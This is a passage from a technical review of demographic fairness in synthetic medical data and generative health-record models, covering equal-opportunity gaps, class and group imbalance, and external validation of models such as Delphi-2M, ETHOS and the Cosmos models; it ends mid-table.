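The two audits of CTGAN may be compatible, because Alattal and colleagues looked at ethnicity by itself, while Salarian and colleagues looked at combinations of attributes. A generator can get the share of women and the share of older people right and still produce too few older women. Bhanot and colleagues found this in synthetic data based on the American Time Use Survey. Sex and age each looked fair separately, but women aged 75 and over were under-represented.

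In the diabetes column, CTGAN and CopulaGAN preserved the ethnic shares, but predictors trained on their records did no better than guessing. TVAE lost some groups but still produced useful training data. Predictors trained on its records also treated the groups more evenly. One of the paper's measures compares a predictor's performance for White and Asian patients with the same true diagnosis, where 1 means equal treatment. For random forests, it was 0.98 with TVAE's records and 1.21 with BayesBoost's, even though BayesBoost tends to add minority patients. A predictor can work for a group missing from its training data if the disease looks much the same in everyone.

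These rankings may not hold elsewhere. The heart data were already synthetic, so a generator similar to the one that made them would have an advantage. The team left the neural generators at their default settings, and the diabetes data provided only about 1,500 people for training. The diabetes test set had about 376 people, with Asian patients the smallest group, so the ratios come from few patients. The paper's group numbers are also inconsistent, so it is uncertain exactly which groups TVAE dropped.

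Log disparity can't detect medically unrealistic records, because it is based only on the number of people in each group. Shuffling the ethnicity column of a real dataset would remove every link between ethnicity and health, but the log disparity would still be exactly zero for every group.

The sleep survey is a real but mild case. HealthGAN produced nearly the right number of people in each age group. For those aged 15 to 24, the synthetic data also showed the real pattern of more sleep at weekends. For people aged 75 and over, average sleep was about right, but its rises and falls over the week often went in the wrong direction. Bhanot and colleagues count this as severe under-representation. But the real averages for older people vary by only about an hour, compared with three hours for the young, so a small random error can reverse a rise or a fall.

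A much larger dataset doesn't remove the problem. Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) used the records of 908,673 adults with diabetes in Andalusia in *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*. Their generator combines an autoencoder with GAN-style training. They ran it five times on one split of the data and on five different splits, producing 800,000 patients each time and discarding about 12% as unusable. Models trained on the synthetic patients to predict kidney disease had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.73 for models trained on real patients. Most of the standard similarity scores were above 0.95.

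The synthetic cohorts nevertheless tended to contain too many women. The generator also made larger relative errors for diseases affecting fewer than 5% of patients. In this dataset, 5% is about 36,000 training patients, so a shortage of examples can't be the main explanation. Part of the reason is that the same absolute error is relatively larger for a rarer disease. An error of half a percentage point is a tenth of a 5% rate but half of a 1% rate. The rest may reflect partial mode collapse, which Ortuño and colleagues describe as a bias toward common, regular patterns.

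They also conclude that the generator strengthened the signals that distinguish women from men. Predictors of sex had AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.80 when trained on synthetic records and tested on real ones, and 0.60 to 0.72 when trained on real records and tested on synthetic ones. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because stronger signals should have made sex easier to predict in the synthetic records, but it was harder. The generator may instead have distorted the signals. They found that the excess of women went with more high blood pressure in women but less of some rare conditions. This finding is also tentative, because the strongest examples come from about 80 diseases and at most ten runs.

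The clearest result concerns how sex differences change with age. In the real data, women have slightly more diagnoses than men in early adulthood, men have more between about 45 and 65, and women have more again in later life. One synthetic cohort followed this curve closely. Another, made from the same training data with a different random seed, fluctuated in ways that make no medical sense, and its distance from the real curve was more than twice as large (0.64 against 0.25). Yet the implausible cohort did marginally better on a standard score for links between pairs of attributes (0.971 against 0.970). A hospital that generated only one cohort and checked only that score could therefore have released the implausible one.

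## How skewed training data leads to unequal performance

A predictor usually gives each patient a risk and flags everyone whose risk reaches a threshold. When a condition is rare in the training data, predicted risks fall and the predictor flags fewer of the patients who have it. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) shows this for several kinds of model. As the rare class became rarer, most of the models found a smaller share of its members, although the few cases they did flag more often belonged to that class.

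The boundary can also move against one particular group. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse how this happens when the training data contain an uneven mix of groups and diagnoses. Their argument applies even if every record is correct and the dataset is very large.

### The equal opportunity gap

Ma and colleagues consider two groups, A and B, and a condition that each person either has or doesn't have, which makes four cells. One predictor serves both groups. It doesn't use group membership as an input, and it flags anyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of true cases that the predictor flags:

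$$\Delta_{\text{EO}}=\big|\Pr(\text{flagged}\mid \text{case},A)-\Pr(\text{flagged}\mid \text{case},B)\big|.$$

If a predictor detects a condition in 80% of the White patients who have it and 65% of the Black patients who have it, the gap is 15 percentage points. False alarms don't affect this gap, which Ma and colleagues always measure in the real population, whatever data the predictor learned from.

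*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equal opportunity for outcomes such as loans, where people who would repay should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In medicine the equivalent benefit is detection, so people who have a disease should have the same chance that the predictor finds it.

### When the condition is rarer in one group

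In a variant of the running example that includes only White and Black patients, the condition occurs in 20% of the 7,100 White patients (1,420 cases) and 10% of the 800 Black patients (80 cases). The odds of having the condition are 0.25 for White patients and 0.11 for Black patients, so the odds ratio (OR) is 2.25.

Ma and colleagues compare a dataset like this with an ideal one, in which extra Black cases raise the Black rate to 20%. Reaching that rate takes 100 more Black cases, a 2.25-fold increase from 80 to 180.

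If 100 patients have nearly identical records and 40 of them have the condition, a predictor that fits the original data well gives each a risk of 40% and flags none. If 20 of the 40 cases are Black, those 20 become 45 in the ideal dataset, so 65 of 125 similar patients have the condition. The predicted risk is then 52%, and the predictor flags them all. If only 4 of the 40 cases are Black, they become 9, and the predicted risk is 45 out of 105, or 43%, which is still too low for the predictor to flag anyone.

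The general formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of a risk divided by one minus the risk. A risk of 50% has log-odds of zero. If $w$ is the Black share of the cases among patients with similar records, moving to the ideal dataset raises their log-odds by

$$\log\big(1+(\text{OR}-1)\,w\big).$$

| Black share of similar cases ($w$) | Shift in log-odds | Risk before | Risk after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
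| 0.5 | 0.49 | 40% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 40% | 43% |
| 0.053 (the share among all cases) | 0.06 | 40% | 42% |

The shift applies to everyone with a similar record, including White patients, so the ideal dataset improves detection in both groups. A gap in detection rates arises because the same number of missed cases lowers the rate more in the group with fewer cases. Suppose the original predictor misses ten cases in White patients and ten in Black patients that the ideal one would catch. Those misses lower the detection rate by 0.7 percentage points for White patients and 12.5 points for Black patients.

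Ma and colleagues prove that a difference in prevalence creates an equal opportunity gap under three conditions. First, Black patients must make up a larger share of the cases just below the boundary (risks between 31% and 50% in this example) than they do overall. Second, enough cases must have scores in that range. Third, the predictor trained on the ideal data must still detect White cases at least as well as Black ones. Equalising the prevalences then narrows the gap by at least an amount that grows with the difference in prevalence and with the excess of Black cases near the boundary.

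The condition about who is near the boundary matters most. If the disease produced the same symptoms and test results in both groups, $w$ would be 0.053 everywhere and there would be no gap. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. When the disease presents alike in both groups and only its prevalence differs, any predictor that ignores group membership detects the same share of cases in each. A difference in prevalence therefore causes unequal detection only if the disease also appears differently in the two groups' records.

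### When one group is smaller

Group size can move the boundary even if the condition is equally common in both groups. Suppose 70% of Black patients with a certain pattern of symptoms have the condition, compared with 40% of White patients with the same pattern. If 900 White and 100 Black patients show the pattern, the pooled risk is 43%, an accurate average that mostly reflects the White patients' risk, and the predictor flags nobody. With 500 of each, the pooled risk would be 55% and the predictor would flag everyone with the pattern.

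In this case Ma and colleagues compare the data with a version that differs only in having groups of equal size. They prove that the gap grows at least in proportion to how far the majority's share exceeds one half, as long as the other influences on the gap stay about as strong. The proof relies on assumptions similar to those for prevalence, and also assumes that, near the boundary, a Black patient is more likely to have the condition than a White patient with the same record.

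That additional requirement is hard to meet. If the pattern were a stronger sign of disease in White patients, equalising the groups would lower the predicted risk. A lower overall prevalence of the disease in the smaller group also makes the requirement harder to meet. So we can't tell which group a predictor will serve worse from the number of patients in each group alone.

Ma and colleagues illustrate both effects with simulated people, whose features they designed to differ between the four cells. They first kept the total at 6,000 and shrank group B from 3,000 people to 60. The gap generally widened, while the predictor's overall performance stayed fairly stable. In another simulation, they kept each group at 3,000 people and reduced the number of cases in group B from 1,500 to 30. The gap widened at first but narrowed at the extreme because the predictor was missing more cases in both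 groups, so a small gap can occur even when detection is poor overall.

The only real dataset that Ma and colleagues use concerns reoffending, so medical evidence has to come from other studies. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, rebuilt published models on a heart failure dataset of 194 men and 105 women. About 32% of each sex died, so the groups differed in size but hardly in death rate. At a 50% threshold, the models missed 36.0% of deaths among women and 28.5% among men. On a second dataset, of coronary artery disease, they missed 24.9% of cases in women and 13.2% in men. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, also found a disadvantage for women when they rebuilt published models of liver disease.

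These results fit the argument about group size but don't confirm it, since heart disease may be harder to predict in women from the available measurements. Straw and colleagues also tried equalising the number of records for women and men with SMOTE, which makes new records by interpolating between existing ones. The share of missed cases in women fell to 4.8% on the coronary data but rose to 85% on the heart failure data. Neither figure is reliable, because a test set for heart failure would contain only about ten real deaths among women, and the reported training set sizes suggest that the team added synthetic records of women before setting aside the test data.

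### Predictors that use the group

The results change if the predictor receives group membership as an input. If prevalence is again 20% in White patients and 10% in Black patients, and the disease looks the same in both groups, a well-fitted predictor that uses ethnicity and gives a White patient a risk of 50% would give a Black patient with an otherwise identical record a risk of 31%. Both figures are correct, but at a 50% threshold the predictor would find fewer of the cases among Black patients than one that ignored ethnicity.

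Pfohl and colleagues describe this as a conflict between equal detection and calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In this situation, the best predictor that uses group membership is calibrated for each group but detects cases at unequal rates. The best predictor that ignores group membership detects cases at equal rates but overestimates risk in the group with lower prevalence. An equal opportunity gap alone therefore does not show that the training data were at fault.

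When a condition is more common in minority groups, including group membership as a predictor tends to help them. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in Southern California after surgery (*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*). Cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. The team flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. The table gives the share of recurrences that the model missed.

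| Group | Race not used | Race used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% |

Using race moved some missed cases from minority to White patients, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank only from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points. False alarms became more common in every minority group. The estimates are also imprecise; for Hispanic patients, the 95% confidence interval for the original 12.0% runs from 6.0% to 18.6%.

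### Changing the threshold

Hospitals can also give each group its own threshold. In the example where the disease looks the same in everyone, thresholds of 50% for White patients and 31% for Black patients would give both groups the same detection rate. Hardt and colleagues show that separate thresholds can achieve equal opportunity without retraining the predictor, if the hospital knows the patient's group when it makes the decision.

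Lowering the decision threshold for a group whose cases are missed more often reduces those misses but causes more false alarms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score used on two groups, in which 50% and 30% of people are true cases. With a shared threshold of 50%, the score misses 28.2% of the cases in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% cuts its missed cases to 26.6%, but the share of its healthy people who get a false alarm rises from 9.3% to 26.9%. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) shows that when the group isn't recorded, the most accurate rule that limits the gap between groups must infer the group from the rest of the record and adjust the threshold according to how certain that inference is.

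Lowering a single threshold for everyone is less effective. The formula for the shift in log-odds holds at any threshold, so the same problem can occur at the 5% that Khor and colleagues used. Of two patients with a risk score of 4%, one would move to 6.3% if $w$ is 0.5 and the other to 4.5% if $w$ is 0.1. No shared threshold can separate them because they start with the same score.

By contrast, adding cases in the existing proportions raises everyone's log-odds equally, which has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, study class imbalance without considering demographic groups. They prove that if the model can represent the true pattern of risk, training on the original data already moves it towards the best possible ranking of patients. Synthetic cases may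 make the estimates less variable, but they also add the generator's errors. If the model is too simple, changing the balance between classes can improve the ranking.

Balancing improves detection but makes the predicted risks less accurate. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 similar patients have the condition, so the balanced predictor's risk estimate of 52% is too high. Flagging all 100 finds the 40 cases but also gives 60 healthy people a false alarm. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on what happens to the people flagged.

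### Errors added by the generator

The ideal dataset adds cases drawn from the real population, which a generator can only approximate. In the example where half of the 40 similar cases are Black, the ideal dataset adds 25 Black cases with that kind of record, and at least 20 are needed to raise the predicted risk to the 50% threshold. A generator that makes the right total number of Black cases but produces this kind of record less than 80% as often as it should would leave these patients below the threshold. If mode collapse removed such records altogether, their predicted risk would stay at 40%.

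Ma and colleagues count the generator's error as a separate loss. They measure it in each cell by total variation distance and weight it by the number of synthetic records added there. The smallest cells need the most synthetic records, so their errors get the most weight, but they also have the fewest real examples for the generator to learn from. In one of their bounds, the worst-case damage to the equal opportunity gap grows with the square root of the weighted error, so cutting that error to a quarter would only halve the damage. Their proof that equalising all four cells narrows the gap holds only when the benefit exceeds this loss.

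A generator can even create an imbalance that the real data didn't have. Suppose the condition occurs in 5% of both groups, as in the original running example, and a hospital releases a synthetic copy to replace the real records. The copy has the right number of Black patients, 800, so their log disparity is zero, but only 20 of them have the condition instead of 40. The prevalence is now 2.5% among Black patients and still 5% in the other group, an odds ratio of about 2.05. A predictor trained on the copy could miss more Black cases for the reasons described above.

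## How well generative models carry over to other populations

The forecasting models that hospitals adopt are often trained on other hospitals' patients. Anything peculiar to those patients, or to how staff recorded their care, can appear in the futures the models generate.

One team tested its large generative model on records from nearly two million people in another country, while others tested theirs only on held-out patients from the same source as the training data.

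### Why a score drops at a new site

A model can do worse at a new hospital for at least four reasons: the hospital has a different mix of groups, the disease is more or less common there, its devices measure differently, or its staff record care differently. These problems need different remedies, but a single overall score doesn't distinguish between them.

The effect of the mix of groups is the easiest to calculate. Suppose again that a predictor detects a condition in 80% of the White patients who have it and 65% of the Black patients. If 10% of the cases at one hospital are Black and the rest are White, it finds 78.5% of all cases. At a hospital where 70% of the cases are Black, it finds 69.5%, although it works exactly as well as before in each group. Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the cases and $s_g$ its detection rate, with primes for the new hospital. The change in the overall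 detection rate is then

$$\sum_g w'_g s'_g-\sum_g w_g s_g=\sum_g (w'_g-w_g)\,s_g+\sum_g w'_g\,(s'_g-s_g).$$

The first sum on the right comes from the mix of groups and the second from changes within groups. If detection at the second hospital also fell to 75% for White patients and 55% for Black patients, the overall rate would drop by 17.5 percentage points, 9 from the mix and 8.5 from worse detection. AUROC doesn't split up as simply, because it also compares patients from different groups.

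If a disease looks the same at both hospitals but is more common at one, a predictor's detection rate and AUROC stay the same, but the share of flagged patients who have the disease changes. For example, a predictor might detect 80% of cases and wrongly flag 10% of healthy people. At a hospital where the disease affects 5% of patients, about 30% of the patients it flags have the disease. At a hospital where the disease affects 1%, only 7% do.

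Researchers can measure the effect of devices by recording the same people with both devices. Recording practice is harder to isolate because it includes which tests staff order, how often they write down a blood pressure and which codes they use. One approach is to convert one hospital's records to the other's format, with the same codes and density of measurements, and score the model again.

### From British volunteers to the Danish population

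Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on 402,799 UK Biobank participants. Its input is a list of diagnoses with the age at which each first appeared, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. The output is a daily rate $\lambda_i$ for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. To sample a future, the program draws the time to the next event from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\sum_j\lambda_j$. The next event is event $i$ with probability

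$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The program adds that event to the history, recalculates the rates and repeats. If the rates add up to 0.0004 per day, the average wait for the next event is 2,500 days, or about seven years. A disease with a rate of 0.0002 per day would come next half the time.

Shmatko and colleagues sampled one future from age 60 for each of about 63,600 held-out participants. The sampled disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones, but individual futures were much less accurate. About 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct in the first year and under 14% after 20 years, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone.

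The team then applied Delphi-2M, without retraining, to registry data on 1.93 million Danes. The average AUROC across diseases was 0.67, against 0.69 for UK Biobank participants in a similar test. Diseases that were easy to predict in Britain also tended to be easy to predict in Denmark (correlation 0.76). This is the strongest external result for any model in this section because the Danish registries cover everyone, not only volunteers.

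The cause of the small drop is unclear. The Danish data had no information on weight, smoking or drinking. Its diagnoses came from a hospital register, whereas UK Biobank also draws on family doctors and participants' own reports, and the team had to convert Danish diagnoses from before 1995 from an older coding system. These differences could account for the whole 0.02 drop. They could also have masked a larger effect, since the team removed any Danish codes that UK Biobank lacked.

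A good AUROC in Denmark shows that the model ranks people well by risk, not that its predicted rates are right. Fry and colleagues found that UK Biobank men in their early seventies die at a rate 46.2% below the national one. If 20 in every 1,000 such men die in a year nationally, a model that had learned the volunteers' rates perfectly could still rank the men correctly by risk, but it would produce only about 11 deaths in 1,000 sampled futures.

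Recruitment also distorts the futures that Delphi-2M generates. Participants had to be alive to join, and most did so between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Lives that the model generates from birth should therefore rarely end in youth, with too few cases of the diseases that kill young adults. The data also include few people over 80, and Shmatko and colleagues warn that the model is unreliable for them.

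The futures also reflect where each diagnosis was recorded. Not every source of diagnoses is available for every UK Biobank participant and period, and a gap in one source removes many diagnoses at once. Delphi-2M has no input for the source of a diagnosis, but the diagnosis itself often indicates the source. Septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, comes from hospital records in 93% of cases, and the model predicts it at eight times the usual rate for people who have any other hospital data. For diseases found only in hospital records, the average increase is tenfold. Part of the increase is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it is an artefact of incomplete data. Sampling could make the artefact worse, because once a future includes one typical hospital diagnosis, the rates of the others go up.

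Ethnicity isn't an input to Delphi-2M either, so two people of different ethnicity with the same history, sex and habits get the same predicted rates. The model still reproduced the lower disease rates that UK Biobank records among White participants and the higher rates in deprived areas, presumably because medical histories and habits differ between these groups. These patterns come from volunteers, and some groups are very small. The whole study has 236 Bangladeshi participants, of whom about 190 would be in the training data. The model's average performance in the Danish data can't show how well it works for them.

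### One hospital's habits

ETHOS is a next-event model like TWICE. In *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained it on 90% of 285,622 patient timelines from MIMIC-IV and kept the rest for testing. It generates at least 100 possible future timelines for each patient.

A hundred futures give a coarse estimate when an event is rare. If the true risk is $p$, the chance that none of $n$ futures contains the event is $(1-p)^n$. About 1.85% of the test admissions ended in death in hospital. For a patient with that risk, there is a 15% chance that all 100 futures end in survival, which would make the predicted risk zero. If one group's risk were 1.5% and another's 2%, the estimates for individual patients would be far too noisy to show the difference.

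Renc and colleagues compared ETHOS with a conventional predictor for women, men and six racial categories. ETHOS had a higher AUROC in every group for predicting death, intensive care and long stays, with the largest improvements for Asian and Hispanic patients. The team describes the estimates as "robust across demographic subgroups" in the abstract, but acknowledges in the discussion that it has not yet done a thorough fairness audit. ETHOS could outperform the other model in every group and still work less well for some groups than for others. Some of the figures must also rest on very few patients. If 3.5% of admissions are of Asian patients, a tenth of MIMIC-IV would contain about 1,500 such admissions and only about 28 deaths.

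These were all patients of the Boston hospital where the training data came from. Renc and colleagues warn that ETHOS could give misleading risks elsewhere unless it is retrained, and their predictions for one patient, who later died, suggest how. When a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, appeared in the record, the predicted risk of a serious event rose from 0.41 to 0.56, then fell again when the result was added. The presence of the test had raised the risk, probably because doctors in Boston order it when they are worried. At a hospital that measured lactate in every new patient, the predicted risk would rise in the same way even for patients whose doctors were not worried.

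In *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025), Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues trained a related next-event model on MIMIC-IV and also tested it on patients at a Chicago hospital. The model has a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers fed it the first 24 hours of each stay and fitted simple predictors to its internal summary of the patient, rather than sampling possible futures. The table compares the test patients at the two hospitals.

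| | Boston | Chicago |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital stays | 90,240 | 53,991 |
| Period | 2008–2019 | 2020–2022 |
| African American | 16.7% | 65.3% |
| Average age | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| Died in hospital | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| In intensive care within 24 hours | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Tokens in the first 24 hours | 97 | 405 |

Burkhart and colleagues report that performance can "seriously degrade" when a model is moved to another population, and that further training on local patients helps. The difference in race may not explain the drop, because the number of tokens differs just as strikingly. Deaths and intensive care are about equally common in the populations, so disease frequency is unlikely to explain the drop for these outcomes.

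Results from an algorithm that flags unusual patients also support the idea that recording practice matters. After training on Boston stays, it flagged 8.7% of the Boston test stays and 48.3% of the Chicago ones. In Chicago, 64.3% of the flagged stays and 66.2% of the others were of African American patients, so race had little to do with being flagged. Flagged patients averaged 467 tokens in Boston and 463 in Chicago, but 87% of those in Boston were in intensive care within a day, compared with only 20% in Chicago.

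MIMIC-IV has frequent vital signs only for intensive care, so a long record from the first day usually means a very sick patient. In Chicago, even the stays that the algorithm classified as normal had 352 tokens, compared with 62 in Boston. A predictor that had learned to associate long records with danger would overestimate the risk of many ordinary patients in Chicago. This doesn't rule out a racial gap, but to find one, researchers would have to compare Boston with Chicago separately for Black and White patients. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, since all the Chicago data date from March 2020 or later.

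### Codes that the model has never met

Pang and colleagues trained CEHR-XGPT on records from about 2.6 million patients in a New York hospital system. They left out anyone with fewer than 20 tokens, which removes people who rarely seek care. To predict an outcome, they sampled 50 possible futures for each of 5,000 held-out patients. This method predicted 30-day readmission for heart failure patients with an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.701 for the same model after further training on that task.

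The team also tested the model on 6,739 patients from Stanford. As in Chicago, they used the model's internal summaries, but in some tests they also continued its training on Stanford data. More than 5,000 codes in the Stanford records did not appear in the New York data. The team dropped events with these codes for the simpler predictors and added the codes to the model's vocabulary for the further training.

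CEHR-XGPT predicted new diagnoses better than all the other models in the comparison, including one trained on Stanford's own patients. Further training raised the average AUROC for new diagnoses by 1.9%, but it made predictions of pancreatic cancer worse. Pang and colleagues suspect that when cases are extremely rare, adjusting the whole network on a few examples makes its predictions worse.

This shows that the summaries carry over to Stanford, but not that the sampled futures do. A next-event model can only generate tokens in its vocabulary, so before the team added the new codes, it could not have generated them. Even with the codes added, it would have to learn from Stanford patients how often each one occurs. Pang and colleagues give their main results for whole cohorts, and these don't show whether the move to Stanford affected some groups more than others.

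Age can cause a similar mismatch. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained next-event models at a children's hospital in Toronto and tested them on adults in MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset. Some versions used the patient's age in days as each event's position in the sequence. A child's record in Toronto would end at around 6,600, the number of days in 18 years, whereas a 60-year-old's in Boston would start near 21,900. Encoding time this way worked better than the alternative in Toronto, but not on the Boston adults. Combining a test and its result in one token helped in both places, even though many codes didn't match.

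### Models trained on over a hundred million patients

The health record software company Epic runs a database called Cosmos that pools patient records from its customers. By August 2025 it covered more than 300 million people and 310 health systems, nearly all in the United States. A model trained on records from so many hospitals should depend less on the practices of any one of them.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Cosmos models, which were trained on the records of 118 million adults. The largest, with a billion parameters, predicts outcomes by sampling possible futures for a patient. On most of 78 tasks, it did at least as well as models trained specifically for the task.

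The team included only patients with at least two in-person visits within two years. This rule was meant to exclude people who get most of their care elsewhere, but it also excludes people who get little care at all. Patients also had to be at least 18 on 1 January 2012. Taken literally, this means that nobody in the data was younger than 31 by 2025, so the model could learn about young adults only from earlier years.

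Waxler and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the patients for testing. These patients came from the same health systems as the rest, so the test doesn't measure how well the model would perform at a hospital outside Cosmos. Holding back whole health systems would have been a stricter test. They also left performance within specific groups to future work.

Risk estimates for rare diseases are coarse, as they are in ETHOS. The team predicted new cases of six diseases by sampling 60 futures per patient, and each disease affected fewer than 1.5% of patients within two years. For a patient with a 1.5% risk, there is a 40% chance that none of the 60 futures would include the disease. The largest model had a higher AUROC than the task-specific models for only one of the six diseases. Accuracy for these diseases was particularly sensitive to the number of futures sampled, so some of the shortfall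 may come from the sampling rather than the model.

Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe the successor, which has 4.3 billion parameters and 172 million patients in its training data. It includes children, whom the earlier models left out. The new paper gives AUROC by age:

| Age | Readmission within 30 days | Asthma attack | Sickle cell crisis | New asthma |
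| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 28 days | 0.718 | | | |
| 28 days to 12 months | 0.788 | | | |
| 13–23 months | 0.818 | | | |
| 2–5 years | 0.854 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.785 |
| 6–11 years | 0.843 | 0.852 | 0.820 | 0.783 |
| 12–17 years | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.742 |
| 18 and over | 0.799 | 0.834 | 0.915 | 0.769 |

The model predicts asthma about as well in children as in adults, but it does clearly worse in children for sickle cell crisis, an episode of severe pain when misshapen blood cells block small vessels. Newborns have the lowest score for readmission because they have almost no history to predict from. A shortage of training data can't be the main reason, since 11.3 million of the training records begin in the first four weeks of life. AUROC also depends on how much patients differ from one another. If some adults with sickle cell disease have a crisis every month and others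 hardly ever have one, they are easier to rank than children whose disease course is only starting to become clear.

Recording practice can also affect the futures because each one can contain only a limited number of tokens. When Nagarathnam and colleagues predicted deaths, they extended futures that ran out of tokens too early and discarded any that were still incomplete. A future in which the patient died always counted as complete. If 6 of 60 futures include a death and 24 of the other 54 are discarded, the predicted risk is 6 out of 36, or 17%, instead of 10%. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that discarding futures mostly affects patients with dense records or long forecasts. If one hospital records four times as many events per day as another, as Chicago did compared with Boston, its patients' futures would reach the limit sooner, and those patients could appear to be at higher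 risk for that reason alone.

Death records are incomplete in Cosmos, as they are in MIMIC-IV, because hospitals may not be told about deaths at home. If people in one group die at home more often, the model will overestimate how long they live.

### Heart and pulse signals

A direct test of whether an ECG generator carries over to other populations would be to train it on one dataset, such as the German PTB-XL, train a predictor on the synthetic ECGs, and score that predictor on patients in another country. Models that only interpret signals provide indirect evidence of what could go wrong.

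AI-PPG Age, a predictive rather than generative model, estimates a person's age from the shape of their average pulse wave. Its developers trained it on data from 212,231 UK Biobank participants. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (Brag, 2026) tested it on 906 surgical patients in Seoul, aged 18 to 92. Its estimates all fell between 38 and 67. They were off by 11.50 years on average, hardly better than the 11.91 years from guessing the mean age for everyone.

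The estimates span close to the same ages at which people joined UK Biobank, so the model may never have learned what the pulse of a 20-year-old or 90-year-old looks like. But the Seoul patients were also under anaesthesia, and some had received drugs that change blood pressure and the shape of the pulse. They came from a different country, and the monitors may have processed the signal differently. Brag attributes the failure to a shift in population, which could mean any of these. Scoring only the patients aged 40 to 69 would remove the effect of unfamiliar ages, and recording the same patients before anaesthesia would show how much it affects the estimates.

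Brag's next experiment shows that the model still held some information about age. Fitting a new final step to Seoul patients reduced the average error to 9.72 years and raised the correlation with true age from 0.31 to 0.56. Stretching the old estimates over a wider range could not have raised the correlation. A general pulse model that had never been trained to predict age had a slightly lower error (9.28 years) when given a new final step in the same way, although its original training data came from only 120 people.

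Fitting a model to local patients introduces the imbalances in the local data. Brag's best predictor, which also used details such as height and blood pressure, had an error of 5.6 years for the 213 people in their fifties, 15.7 years for the 96 people aged 20 to 40, and 13.4 years for the 45 people aged 80 or over. If a user asked a pulse generator trained on UK Biobank for the pulse of a 90-year-old, the model would have to extrapolate from people at least 15 years younger, and the result might still look plausible.

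Other signal models have performed better at a new hospital. Gustafsson, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SignalMC-MED*, tested pretrained models on ECG and pulse recordings from 22,256 emergency visits that none of the models had trained on. They used the models only to summarise the signals, then fitted a simple predictor to the summaries for each of 20 tasks. Age predictions based on the best model, which had trained on both types of signal, had a correlation of 0.82 with patients' actual ages. Differences between devices seem to have mattered less than one might expect, because a model trained only on ECGs came second even when the input was a pulse signal. Fitting the predictors to local patients probably helped a great deal, as it did in Seoul.

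### Scale and the gaps between groups

Larger models usually have better average accuracy. Waxler and colleagues found that predictions improved steadily with model size, and the newer Cosmos model raised the AUROC for adult readmission from 0.772 to 0.799. For new diseases, the changes were small, ranging from a 1.7% loss for asthma to a 1.9% gain. Among the signal models that Gustafsson and colleagues tested, larger versions were not reliably better than smaller ones. Delphi-2M has only about two million parameters because a larger network brought no benefit with data from UK Biobank's half a million people.

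None of these results shows whether scale has narrowed the gaps between groups. That would require comparing small and large models separately for each group, and neither Cosmos paper does this by race or sex. Renc and colleagues expect ETHOS to improve with larger and more diverse data but haven't tested that yet. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, calls the behaviour of health record models on new groups of patients "poorly characterised".

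Cosmos has enough patients to test how well generative models carry over across race and sex. The newer model's test set includes 2.7 million Black patients, 197,000 American Indian or Alaska Native patients and nearly 80,000 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. But sampling many futures for each patient takes a lot of computation, so the team used about 5,000 patients for most tasks. A random sample of that size would include only about 50 American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 20 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues drew a separate sample for each age group to compare ages, and they could do the same for race.

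## Collecting, pooling and resampling real data

Researchers can balance a dataset by recruiting more people from underrepresented groups, adding records from other hospitals, or resampling the records they already have. Most studies have tested these methods on predictive models, but a generative model would learn from the same records.

### Changing who is in the training data

In *Investigation of the Impact of Demographic Imbalance in the Training Data*, Aston, Krishnadas and colleagues (2026) trained models at Britain's National Physical Laboratory to detect atrial fibrillation in pulse recordings. They varied the sex, age, ethnicity or body mass index of the patients in the training data. The recordings were 4.9 million 30-second segments from 6,131 critical care patients in MIMIC-III. The table counts the high-quality segments for four ethnic groups.

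| Group | Normal rhythm | Atrial fibrillation | Share with fibrillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
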